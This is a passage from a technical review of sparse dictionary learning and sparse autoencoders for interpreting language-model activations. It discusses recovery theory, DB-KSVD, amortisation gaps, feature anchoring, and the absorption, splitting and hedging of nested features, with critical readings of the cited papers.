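| Novikov and White | Overcomplete, with the restricted isometry property and evenly spread atoms | Just under d/(log d)⁶ | Up to about d⁴ | Weighted covariances and intersections |

These rates describe what happens as d grows and omit constants, so they can mislead at practical sizes. With natural logarithms and every constant set to one, d/(log d)⁶ is about 0.01 for d = 2,304 and overtakes √d only when d reaches about 10²⁰.

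### Assumptions that activations are unlikely to meet

All of these guarantees assume nearly random supports. Novikov and White, for example, draw every set of k atoms with equal probability. In text, features occur together because of grammar and subject matter, and some are far more common than others. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) explains how co-occurrence can make the 2015 weighting method fail. If a group of atoms usually appears together, the weighted data may vary most along the sum of the group, and the algorithm returns that sum as if it were an atom.

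Their own algorithm needs only a small fraction of the activations to have random supports, and the rest can have arbitrary ones. It generates many candidate directions and tests each candidate b by computing |b · x| across the data. For a true atom, the values are near zero when the feature is absent and at one or above when it is present. For a direction far from every atom, either a noticeable share of the values fall in between, or almost none reach one. The algorithm handles nearly √d active atoms per activation, or nearly d^(2/3) if all supports are random. Nobody knows whether ordinary text supplies even a small share of effectively random combinations of features.

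The test also assumes that non-zero coefficients have random signs and a minimum size that separates them from zero, whereas a network's features may be non-negative and arbitrarily weak. Novikov and White point out that subtracting one activation from another makes the coefficients symmetric about zero, but this can double the number of active atoms. Noise is harder to handle, since Novikov and White's model has none, and Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan allow only errors that shrink as the problem grows and are far smaller than the reconstruction error of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

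An algorithm may work well even where its guarantee does not apply. Arora and colleagues noted in 2015 that simple alternating methods outperformed earlier algorithms that had proofs.

### K-SVD on language-model activations

Until recently, implementations of K-SVD had handled only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, scaled it to millions of activations with thousands of dimensions. Their double-batch version makes three main changes:

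- **Coding.** It uses plain matching pursuit, which does not refit earlier coefficients. Computing DᵀD and DᵀX in advance reduces each choice of an atom to finding the largest entry in a list and updating the list.
- **Atom updates.** Ordinary K-SVD updates one atom at a time, since each update depends on the last. DB-KSVD updates a batch of atoms in parallel, one per processor, before sharing the results. It computes only the leading singular vector of each Eⱼ.
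- **Data.** Each round uses a new batch of 65,536 activations instead of the whole data set.

Updating atoms in parallel is not equivalent to the original algorithm, because each update does not account for changes to the other atoms in the same batch, but Valentin and colleagues found that this hardly slowed convergence. They ran 40 rounds on 2.6 million activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google with d = 2,304. With 4,096 atoms and k = 20, this took about eight minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days for a basic implementation, extrapolated from a smaller problem. The time per round also rises sharply in places, from 11 seconds at k = 40 to 338 seconds at k = 80.

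The DB-KSVD paper compares its dictionaries with published sparse autoencoders on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD did better than the basic type of sparse autoencoder on every measure except automated interpretability and one setting of sparse probing. Automated interpretability tests whether a short description of an atom predicts where it is active, and sparse probing tests whether a few atoms can identify a known concept. DB-KSVD was broadly level with newer types of sparse autoencoder, again except on automated interpretability. Results were similar with 16,384 atoms and on Pythia-160M, a smaller language model.

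On DINOv2, a family of image models, the pattern was different. The table gives the results for 4,096 atoms and k = 32.

| Model | Method | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one atom | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S (d = 384) | Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.915 | 0.723 |
| | DB-KSVD | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
| DINOv2-B (d = 768) | Sparse autoencoder | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.797 |
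| | DB-KSVD | 0.817 | 0.893 | 0.802 |

In these image tests, Valentin and colleagues coded both dictionaries by matching pursuit to compare the atoms alone. This may have disadvantaged the autoencoders, which had learned their atoms together with a different encoder. DB-KSVD gave better reconstructions, but its individual atoms were no better at identifying an image's class. About half of DB-KSVD's coefficients were negative, so one atom can stand for two features that point in opposite directions.

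Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the best possible result. The evidence for this is weak. Both methods try to reconstruct activations from a few atoms, so they would share any fault that comes from this objective. The comparison also does not match atoms between the two dictionaries, which could contain different atoms even though their scores are similar.

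### Limits on size and sparsity

The paper also uses existing theory to estimate how many atoms one can hope to recover. The coherence bound, k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, is highest when the coherence takes its lowest possible value for m atoms in d dimensions,

μ = √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

so the guaranteed k grows only like √d. For Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, even an ideal dictionary has this guarantee only up to k = 36 with 4,096 atoms and k = 26 with 16,384. Two of the three sparsity levels in the experiments, 40 and 80, are beyond it, though codes may still be unique there.

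In DB-KSVD's dictionaries of 4,096 atoms, a noticeable number of atoms were almost parallel to another atom, especially at small k. To discourage this, Valentin and colleagues divided the atoms into groups of increasing size and fitted each group to what the previous ones had left unexplained, an idea they took from "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders. This reduced coherence and improved automated interpretability, but made predictions from the reconstructed activations slightly worse. With 16,384 atoms, coherence was fairly low even without the groups, and the groups no longer improved interpretability much.

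The number of atoms is also limited by the amount of data. Valentin and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Alexander Jung and colleagues for Gaussian coefficients and noise, in which the number of activations needed grows at least like m² divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. Four times as many atoms then need at least sixteen times as much data. (A summary on the blog of the Stanford AI Lab reverses both relations. It has recoverable atoms growing with the square of the number of samples, and active atoms with the square of the dimension, where both should be square roots.)

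In the experiments, reconstruction error stopped improving after about 1.3 million activations for both dictionary sizes. This is consistent with the m² rule, because the rule concerns how accurately one can recover the true atoms, and a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing those atoms.

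## Sparse autoencoders as approximate solvers

K-SVD and its relatives code each activation by solving a separate optimisation problem, which is called per-sample inference. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses amortised inference instead, which means that one trained encoder predicts all the codes. Its encoder and decoder are:

z = σ(W(x − c) + b) and x̂ = Dz + c

The SAE has m units. Each has a row of the encoder matrix W, an entry of the bias b, and an atom, which is a column of D. The vector c is an offset shared by all activations, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets many entries to zero. In the basic version, σ is ReLU and gradient descent adjusts all the parameters together to minimise the average of

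‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The decoder is the linear model from earlier sections, and the loss is the usual dictionary learning objective apart from a constant, but z must come from the encoder. The encoder computes exactly the first pass of non-negative ISTA when c = 0, W = Dᵀ/L and every entry of b is −λ/L. For the three atoms at 120 degrees and x = 2d₁ + d₂, that pass gave (0.9, 0, 0), and the second feature appeared only on the second pass. An SAE has no second pass, although training can produce a better W than this one.

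### ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

As in ISTA, the L1 penalty lowers the coefficients of the active atoms. JumpReLU and TopK avoid this by limiting the number of active units without penalising the size of their activations. The last column of the table shows the output of each function for the values (2, 0.6, 0.1, −0.3).

| Function | Rule | How training controls sparsity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative values to zero | L1 penalty | (2, 0.6, 0.1, 0) |
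| JumpReLU | Keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, here 0.5 | Penalty on the number of active units | (2, 0.6, 0, 0) |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest values, here k = 1 | Fixed k, no penalty needed | (2, 0, 0, 0) |

A ReLU unit has to lower its bias to set the value 0.1 to zero, which also lowers its output when the feature is strong. JumpReLU avoids this by setting values below a threshold to zero and leaving larger values unchanged. Its penalty changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses a smoothed version of the step. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, selects the largest values across a whole batch, so some activations can use more atoms than others.

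### What one pass cannot compute

All three functions output either zero or the unit's input value unchanged, which limits their accuracy even when the dictionary is known. For the same three atoms, with non-negative features of which at most two are active, let pᵢ = dᵢ · x. If features 1 and 2 are active, feature 2 has strength ⅔(p₂ − p₃). If features 2 and 3 are active, it has strength ⅔(p₂ − p₁). Unit 2 must use the same linear formula in both cases, so an SAE with one unit per feature will get some of these strengths wrong however long it is trained.

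O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, first stated this problem formally for SAEs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes an encoder predicts and the best codes an unrestricted solver could find. They prove that this gap cannot be zero for an encoder of this form when there are more features (m) than dimensions (d) and two or more features can be active at once, even if the activation determines the code uniquely. This is because Wx lies in a subspace of at most d dimensions, and applying a fixed function to each of its entries cannot recover codes that span m dimensions.

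The theorem does not quantify the gap. To test the encoder alone, O'Neill and Klindt trained encoders directly on the true codes of synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features. Networks with a hidden layer predicted the codes better than the SAE encoder, and wider hidden layers did better still.

### Is an exact solver too strong?

Scale was one of two reasons Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave in 2023 for choosing SAEs over classical dictionary learning, since they trained on about eight billion activations. Each iteration of FISTA multiplies by D and by its transpose, so 200 iterations take about 400 times as much computation as one pass through an encoder of the same size. Valentin and colleagues' fast version of K-SVD weakens this argument for dictionaries with thousands of atoms, but nobody has shown that it works with tens of millions.

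Their other reason was that iterative methods might be "too strong", recovering from the activations features that the model itself cannot access. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, so a language model presumably does not do it. An SAE's encoder resembles the model's own MLP layers (blocks that apply a linear map, a nonlinearity and another linear map), so they expected it to be about as good as those layers at extracting features.

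But the rest of a model may be much more powerful than one encoder. In the example with three atoms, the strength of feature 2 is

z₂ = ⅔ ReLU(p₂ − min(p₁, p₃)), where min(p₁, p₃) = p₁ − ReLU(p₁ − p₃)

Two successive ReLU layers compute this exactly, so a model with two more MLP layers could use a strength that the SAE estimates incorrectly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun that a trained network of 10 to 20 layers can match the codes FISTA finds in 100 or more iterations. Many language models are deeper than that, but there is no evidence here that they do this computation.

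The rest of the model can also be weaker than the encoder. Bricken and colleagues studied the MLP activations of a one-layer language model, which pass through little more than a linear map before becoming scores for the next word. The SAE's nonlinear encoder could therefore already extract features that the rest of the model could not.

Using a weak encoder does not ensure that the network can access the features an SAE finds, though the concern about inaccessible features is reasonable. Even if the encoder is only as powerful as the network's own layers, it may read different directions than they do, because the SAE learns W only to reconstruct activations. A weak encoder can also distort the atoms, because training fits the dictionary to whatever codes the encoder can produce. Ablation and steering test more directly whether the network uses a direction.

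### When a tied autoencoder recovers the features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies when the minimum of the SAE loss gives the true features. It analyses a simplified SAE with no biases, no sparsity penalty and tied weights (W = Dᵀ).

Suppose D is the true dictionary and only feature i is active. The encoder's value for unit j is then zᵢ(dⱼ · dᵢ), which equals zᵢ when j = i. If no two atoms have a positive cosine, every other value is zero or negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and the code is exact. Cui and colleagues prove that this solution is optimal in the limit where features are so rare that two almost never occur together. It is also the only optimal solution, apart from the order of the units, if the SAE has exactly as many units as there are features.

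The condition on the cosines is very restrictive, because a d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d directions with no positive cosine between any two of them. For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the limit is 4,608 features. The paper's synthetic test used 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40, so some cosines must have been positive. Each unit still responded to fewer true features as sparsity increased, which supports the general claim that sparsity helps but does not test the theorem under its assumptions.

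When several features are active, an encoder with the true atoms gives the code ReLU(DᵀDz), which can be wrong in two ways. In an example of what Cui and colleagues call feature shrinking, feature 1 has its own axis, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. The encoder turns the strengths z = (0.5, 1, 0.8) into (0.5, 0.2, 0), so feature 2, the strongest, appears weaker than feature 1. In an example of feature vanishing, the three atoms are 120 degrees apart, and the encoder turns (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) into (0.3, 0, 0).

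These errors are only partly due to the SAE. In the first example, the strengths (0.5, 0.2, 0) produce the same activation as the true ones, so no decoder can distinguish them. In the second, the sparsest non-negative code is (0.4, 0.2, 0), so an exact solver would find the second feature but, like the SAE, would miss the third.

The paper also claims that the true atoms minimise the loss at any level of sparsity if they form opposed pairs or regular polygons and the SAE has at least as many units as there are features. For polygons this cannot be right without an upper limit on the number of units. Since

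x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

an SAE with two units per dimension, one for each sign, can copy every activation exactly. Four such units reconstruct the second example perfectly, whereas the true atoms leave an error half as long as the activation. The conclusion that full separation of features is impossible at realistic sparsity therefore goes too far. It rests on a model that lacks the biases, the sparsity penalty and the separate encoder weights of most SAEs.

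### Reweighting the reconstruction error

If the decoder D has the true atoms and the error in the code is e = z − ẑ, then the error in the activation is De. The SAE loss therefore measures ‖De‖², but we want to measure ‖e‖². Cui and colleagues propose weighting the error in each coordinate of the activation, with smaller weights for coordinates that mix more features. They use variance to estimate how much a coordinate mixes features.

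On synthetic data, the weights reduced the error in the true features when sparsity was low. In TopK SAEs trained on each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, the automated interpretability score rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points (range 0.8 to 6.9). This is evidence that the units became easier to describe, but not that they matched the model's features more closely.

Reweighting cannot close the gap completely, because an overcomplete dictionary D allows non-zero errors e for which De = 0, and these do not affect the loss however the coordinates are weighted. The method also assumes that individual coordinates are meaningful, which Elhage and colleagues argued is not generally true of spaces whose axes are arbitrary.

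### Zero loss without recovery

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cover SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, as well as transcoders. They approximate the loss by the error on each feature presented alone. That error is zero whenever

dᵢ = D̂σ(Wdᵢ) for every true atom dᵢ

where D̂ is the learned dictionary. Many choices of W and D̂ satisfy these equations. In an experiment with four features in three dimensions, Tang and colleagues obtained a loss close to zero although the learned directions matched none of the true ones.

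How far this applies to real SAEs depends on how sparse the codes must be. The copying solution also achieves zero loss without recovering anything, but it may need up to d active units. If only one unit can be active, D̂σ(Wdᵢ) is a multiple of a single learned atom, so zero loss requires the learned dictionary to contain every true direction.

Training can also stop before the loss reaches zero. In another example from the paper, two features with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur one at a time and count equally in the loss. The SAE has two units, and only the one with the larger positive value may be active. Unit 1 has the encoder row (1, 1) and the atom (½, ½). Unit 2's encoder row and atom are both zero.

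Either feature gives unit 1 the value 1, so the reconstruction is (½, ½) for both. The squared error is ½ for each feature and the total loss is 1, although the true dictionary would make it zero. The atom (½, ½) is the best one for these codes because it is the average of the two activations, and with this atom the best coefficient for both features is 1. Unit 2 is dead, and a small change to its weights leaves its value below that of unit 1, so the loss stays at 1.

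Competition between units matters here because, with plain ReLU, moving unit 2's encoder row and atom slightly toward (1, −1) would lower the loss.

Tang and colleagues claim that if some encoder can assign several features to one unit, a trap like this exists for that assignment. The claim is too general, because the example works only if both features have equal weight. If feature 1 has twice the weight, alternately refitting the atom and the encoder moves unit 1 toward feature 1 until it no longer responds to feature 2. The SAE then has one unit that represents only feature 1, one dead unit, and no unit for feature 2.

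In both versions, the remedy is to revive the dead unit. Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 units on Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps and found that resetting dead units after 5,000 steps lowered the final loss. They also use their theory to explain feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of the role of a more general one.

The theory applies only when features are active extremely rarely. The error in its approximation is at most n²C(1 − S)², where n is the number of features, 1 − S is the probability that a given feature is active, and C is the largest squared reconstruction error. The paper's benchmark has 1,000 features that are each active 1% of the time, which gives a bound of 100C, too large to constrain the error.

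### Feature anchoring

If many solutions fit equally well, knowing a few of the true directions might help to choose between them. Feature anchoring, which Tang and colleagues propose, reserves one unit for each known direction aᵢ and adds a penalty

λₐ Σ (‖wᵢ − aᵢ‖² + ‖d̂ᵢ − aᵢ‖²)

where wᵢ is the unit's encoder row and d̂ᵢ its atom. The remaining units train as usual.

The benchmark has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs had 16,000 units. Tang and colleagues supplied 100 of the true directions and tested recovery on the others. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine with at least one encoder row exceeded 0.95 in absolute value.

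| SAE | Recovered without anchors | Recovered with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.90% | 87.63% |
| BatchTopK | 84.80% | 89.38% |
| Matryoshka | 83.70% | 87.32% |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |

Knowing a tenth of the true dictionary therefore improved recovery of the rest by three to five percentage points at best. Reducing k helped more. A TopK SAE with k = 32 recovered every feature without anchors, compared with 86.7% at k = 128. An average of ten features were active, so the smaller k was closer to the true sparsity.

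The zeros for ReLU and JumpReLU are hard to interpret because the test compares encoder rows with true atoms, and a good probe for a feature need not be parallel to its atom. Comparing the decoder with the atoms would have been fairer. Another table in the paper lists 85.5% recovery for an anchored ReLU SAE in what appears to be the same setting. It also lists 100% recovery with an average best cosine of 0.436, which is impossible if recovery requires a cosine of at least 0.95.

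The true directions in embeddings from CLIP, an image model, are unknown, so Tang and colleagues used the average embeddings of 30 labelled image classes as anchors and measured recovery against class averages. The recovered share rose from zero to about 24%. This measures agreement with the labels, and a class average may combine many of the model's features. For a language model, nobody has a verified list of even a tenth of the features, and the only anchors researchers can supply are directions they can find without a dictionary.

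### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

An SAE can fail because its atoms are wrong or because its encoder assigns the wrong coefficients to good atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to separate these causes with synthetic data and tested the methods on combinations of features absent from training.

The three atoms in a plane show why new combinations are a hard test. Suppose that only the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} occur in training, with strengths between 0 and 1, and that a linear probe must detect whether z₁ exceeds one half. A probe orthogonal to d₂ outputs z₁ on the first pair and −z₃ on the second, so it makes no mistakes. On the new pair {1, 3}, it outputs z₁ − z₃. If the strengths are independent and uniform, it misses three quarters of the inputs where z₁ exceeds one half. A sparse decoder with the true dictionary would still classify every input correctly.

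An encoder can fail on the new pair for a similar reason. In a toy experiment of this kind, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder. The encoder then recovered the training combinations almost perfectly but assigned every activation from the new pair to combinations from training. A more powerful encoder can thus close the gap on familiar data and still leave a large gap on new combinations.

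The larger experiments used random dictionaries with 50 to 10,000 features, usually with ten active, and enough dimensions for sparse recovery to be possible. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test.

The main recovery score matches each true feature to one entry of the learned code and averages the correlations, so perfect recovery scores 1. The comparison included several types of SAE and two methods that use FISTA. The "oracle" ran FISTA with the true dictionary, while DL-FISTA learned a dictionary by alternating between running FISTA and updating the atoms.

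The oracle scored well at every size, though the paper gives the oracle's minimum score as 0.95 in the results and 0.83 in the conclusion. DL-FISTA also did well with up to 500 features, and a classifier trained on its codes correctly classified 92% of the new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With 10,000 features, DL-FISTA's recovery score fell to about 0.3. It scored about equally on old and new combinations, which suggests a poor dictionary rather than a failure to generalise.

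More data helped DL-FISTA but not the SAEs. With 100 features, DL-FISTA's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training activations to 0.98 with 1,000. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 with up to 100,000 activations, and JumpReLU SAEs fell below 0.1.

This makes the result at 10,000 features hard to interpret. Those runs used only 5,000 training activations, fewer than the number of atoms to learn, and each feature was active in about five of them on average. In the runs with 100 features and 1,000 activations, each feature was active in about 100. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck at scale, but they varied the amount of data only at the smaller size. DL-FISTA might have done much better at 10,000 features with enough data.

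### Swapping the encoder

To test the encoder directly, they froze each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, starting from either zero or the encoder's codes. Both starting points gave the same result, as expected for a convex problem. In most cases the score stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes.

The paper is inconsistent about the effect of the swap, describing it in one place as no meaningful improvement and in another as a consistent benefit. A search over sparsity penalties gives clearer evidence. With 5,000 features, the best penalty raised the score of some SAE dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the oracle's 0.95. Better inference helps a little but cannot make up for atoms that point in the wrong directions.

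TopK with 100 features was an exception. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 using the TopK dictionary. In the experiment on training data, the TopK encoder had levelled off at less than half that score, so the encoder seems to have been the main problem at this size. Starting from the TopK dictionary, DL-FISTA reached 0.94 in five rounds of updates, compared with about 50 from a random start.

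According to the main account, this advantage disappeared with 5,000 features, but a figure caption gives TopK's cosines as above 0.9 at every size. The codes at 5,000 features were certainly poor. The TopK SAE activated about ten units per input, the correct number, but only 3% of them matched features that were present. ReLU activated about 120 units and JumpReLU about 300, with less than 1% correct.

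### Sparse probing on language models

On real activations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not compare atoms with a true dictionary. They trained classifiers on the codes instead, using eight tasks such as identifying a person's profession, the topic of a news story or the language of a text. On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms and three runs per method, the average accuracies were:

| Input to the classifier | Average accuracy |
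|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 95.79% |
| Original activations (linear probe) | 95.62% |
| TopK SAE codes | 94.63% |

DL-FISTA did better than the TopK SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and better than the linear probe on six. On the smaller Pythia-70M, it scored 92.38%, while an SAE and the linear probe both scored 92.21%.

These results show that per-sample inference is practical with 16,384 atoms and preserves slightly more of the information these tasks need. They do not measure how well the dictionary was recovered. The linear probe uses no dictionary and comes within 0.2 points of DL-FISTA, so high accuracy does not require correct atoms. The tasks also don't test new combinations of features, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text.

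## Correlated and nested features

When one feature occurs only together with another, the dictionary that optimizes the training objective can be the wrong one. In that case, a better encoder or more data can bring the learned dictionary closer to the wrong dictionary.

Every labrador is a dog, so the child feature "labrador" never occurs without its parent, "dog". Let their atoms, d₁ for the parent and d₂ for the child, be perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with strength one. The activation is then d₁ on 20% of inputs, d₁ + d₂ on 5%, and zero on the rest.

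With the true atoms, the code for d₁ + d₂ is (1, 1), whose L1 norm is 2. If the merged atom a = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 replaces d₂, a single coefficient of √2 reconstructs the same activation exactly, which lowers the L1 norm to about 1.41.

| Dictionary | L1 norm, parent alone (20%) | L1 norm, both present (5%) | Average L1 norm | Average number of active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: d₁, d₂ | 1 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
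| Merged: d₁, a | 1 | 1.41 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

The true and merged dictionaries both have two atoms and no reconstruction error, so only the sparsity penalty separates them, and a perfect optimiser would choose the merged one. No other dictionary of unit-length atoms can do better, because the L1 norm of an exact code is never smaller than the length of the activation. Penalising the number of active atoms instead of the L1 norm gives the same ranking. Tang and colleagues attribute such merging to training getting stuck before it reaches the optimum, but here the optimum itself contains the merged atom.

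### Absorption and splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The parent feature keeps its own atom, but that atom stays off whenever the child feature is present, and the child's atom contains both the parent's direction and the child's.

In one experiment, an SAE with four units was trained on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the rarer feature's atom became the sum of the two features' directions, while the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

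Their proof that absorption lowers the L1 penalty needs a small repair, because it gives the merged atom a length of √2 and so overstates the saving. If δ is the amount of the parent's direction mixed into the child's atom, and all atoms have length one, the L1 norm when both features are present is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, so the conclusion stands.

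One of their examples comes from a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Unit 6510 fires on most words that begin with "S", but not on "short". Unit 1085 fires on "short" in its various spellings. Its atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of unit 6510's. But unit 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When the model had to name the word's first letter, removing unit 1085 had by far the largest effect of any unit. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from its atom, removing the unit had almost no effect.

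*A is for Absorption* (2024) found absorption in every SAE it tested, more often in wider and sparser ones. Its measure counts only cases where the parent's unit is completely off and one other unit clearly takes over. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the measure to cases where the parent's unit fires weakly or several units share its role.

Weak firing is common when feature strengths vary, because a merged atom represents the two features in a fixed ratio. In another toy experiment, the parent's strength varied around 1. When both features had strength 1, the parent's unit fired at 0.22, just enough to correct the total. It did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

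Even when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's unit fired at only 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. Suppose codes may be negative, atoms are perpendicular, and features have equal positive strengths. Under the local optimality condition of Gribonval and Schnass, the true child atom is then stable only if the child occurs alone more often than with its parent. Non-negative codes make the child atom less prone to tilt toward the parent, because reconstructing a lone child from a tilted atom would require a negative coefficient on the parent.

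Feature splitting is a related effect in which the parent has no atom of its own. Suppose every input with the feature "starts with L" also has exactly one of two children, "capital L" or "lowercase l". With the three true atoms, each input's coefficients have an L1 norm of 2. With two merged atoms, one for each kind of L, the norm is 1.41. Chanin and colleagues found a split like this in a Gemma SAE. They consider it less of a problem than absorption, because the two atoms together still cover all the words and are easy to find. An atom that has lost some of its inputs to absorption looks complete until someone tests it on a word it misses, such as "short".

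### A condition that every optimum must satisfy

Dorrell's condition on the cosines between atoms explains both effects. The objective is the average over all activations of

‖x − Dz − b‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁, with z ≥ 0 and atoms of length one

where b is an offset shared by all activations. The codes are free, as in per-sample inference, so any distortion comes from the objective and not from a weak encoder.

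At an optimum, no small change can lower this value. Dorrell considers changes that add a little of the other atoms' coefficients to those of atom i, across the whole data set. The effect on the reconstruction depends on the cosines between atom i and the others. But the change may push some of atom i's coefficients below zero on inputs where it was off. Raising all of atom i's coefficients by a constant makes them nonnegative again but increases the L1 norm. The dictionary can be optimal only if this increase always offsets any gain from the change.

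To state the result, divide each coefficient zⱼ by atom j's average over the data and subtract one. Call this uⱼ. It equals −1 whenever atom j is off. For every atom i,

(−cos θᵢ₁, …, −cos θᵢₘ) must lie in the convex hull of {u : zᵢ = 0}

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between atoms i and j, and the convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the listed vectors. For a single pair, this means that −cos θᵢⱼ must lie between the lowest and highest values that uⱼ takes while atom i is off.

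The true dictionary in the example fails the condition. The child is off whenever the parent is off, so u for the child is −1 on all those inputs, while −cos θ is 0 for perpendicular atoms. The condition would hold only if cos θ were 1, which would make the two atoms identical. By the same reasoning, any dictionary with an atom that is active only when another is also fails the condition.

The merged dictionary, whose atoms have a cosine of 0.71, satisfies the condition. While d₁ is off, u for the merged atom ranges from −1 to 19, and while the merged atom is off, u for d₁ ranges from −1 to 4. Both ranges include −0.71. Absorption has turned two nested features into two exclusive categories, "labrador" and "dog other than labrador", and splitting does the same with several children. Exclusive categories with perpendicular atoms satisfy the condition as long as some inputs belong to none of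 them. Finding split features in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the broader concept.

Dorrell also tested the condition's prediction about trained SAEs, using one with 24,576 atoms trained on layer 8 activations of GPT-2 small on web text. Among about 3,700 frequently active atoms, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the prediction on similar text. The test is lenient, because a single input with the child on and the parent off can be enough for a pair to pass.

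English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one atom responds to foreign phrases such as "Le Monde Diplomatique" in English text but is active almost everywhere on French Wikipedia, so some grammar atoms fire only while it is active. On activations from other layers, the SAE had 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6 and only three at layer 10. It no longer reconstructed the layer 10 activations at all, so a low count does not mean that a dictionary fits.

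### Residuals, opposed pairs and very wide dictionaries

A similar condition limits which features an optimal dictionary can leave out. Let v be the direction of a missing feature, s its strength minus its average, and σ² the variance of s. For every atom dᵢ, −dᵢ · v must lie within the range of λs/σ² on inputs where atom i is off. A feature that varies widely on those inputs can stay in the residual without changing atom i. But if the dictionary has an atom for "dog" and none for "labrador", then "labrador" is always absent when the "dog" atom is off. On those inputs s is constant, so the range shrinks to one negative number and the "dog" atom has to tilt toward "labrador", even if the network's two directions are perpendicular.

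Dorrell also explains why dense units, which are active on a large share of inputs, can come in pairs. In 2025 Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues found dense units in SAEs for Gemma 2 that were active on 10% to 50% of inputs and arranged in pairs with opposite atoms. The pairs disappeared when the team allowed negative coefficients. Suppose the activations vary along a single line. With a very small penalty, the best offset b is the median, and reconstructing the values on either side of it requires an atom pointing in that direction. If more than half the values equal the minimum, the median is also the minimum and one atom is enough. Otherwise the optimum has exactly two atoms, pointing in opposite directions. A dense pair may therefore represent a single variable, with one unit for values above the median and the other for values below it.

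The bound on the L1 norm becomes a problem with very many atoms, because any activation that uses two different atoms would have a lower loss with its own atom pointing straight at it. A global optimum therefore gives every activation its own atom, except that activations on the same ray from b share one and those within λ of b need none. Dorrell concludes that splitting can stop once the dictionary covers all the rays. On synthetic data shaped like a cross, a dictionary with 30 atoms used only four, but language-model activations are unlikely to fall on so few rays.

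This can happen even when features are not nested. Demian Till pointed out in 2024 that an SAE with spare atoms can lower its L1 penalty by adding one for "red triangle" alongside those for "red" and "triangle". If the two features are independent and each occurs on 10% of inputs, the extra atom lowers the average L1 norm from 0.200 to about 0.194.

### Too few atoms

A dictionary that is too small has a different fault, in which a unit for a parent feature also partly represents the child. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single unit on two perpendicular features. In one experiment, the features had the same frequencies as in the running example. The ideal unit would represent only the parent, but the trained unit's cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent.

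Reconstruction error alone explains this result. Ignoring biases, an atom equal to d₁ gives an error of 1 whenever the child is present, or 0.05 on average. Tilting the atom 13 degrees toward the child lowers the average error to 0.038, because it recovers part of the child while making the reconstruction only slightly worse when the parent appears alone. At that angle the ratio of the two cosines is 0.24, close to the trained result.

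Correlation without nesting can also cause hedging. When the child was present on 20% of inputs with the parent and 10% of those without it, the unit mixed in some of the child under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When the two percentages were reversed, the unit mixed in a negative amount of the child, and a stronger penalty did not help. SAEs with two units recovered both features in these two cases. When the features were independent, the unit did not mix them, but the offset picked up the missing feature at its average strength.

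| Effect | What happens to the atoms | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | The parent's atom has gaps, and the child's atom includes the parent | Sparsity |
| Splitting | Several finer atoms replace the parent's | Sparsity, with atoms to spare |
| Hedging | One atom mixes a represented feature with a missing one | Reconstruction error, with too few atoms |

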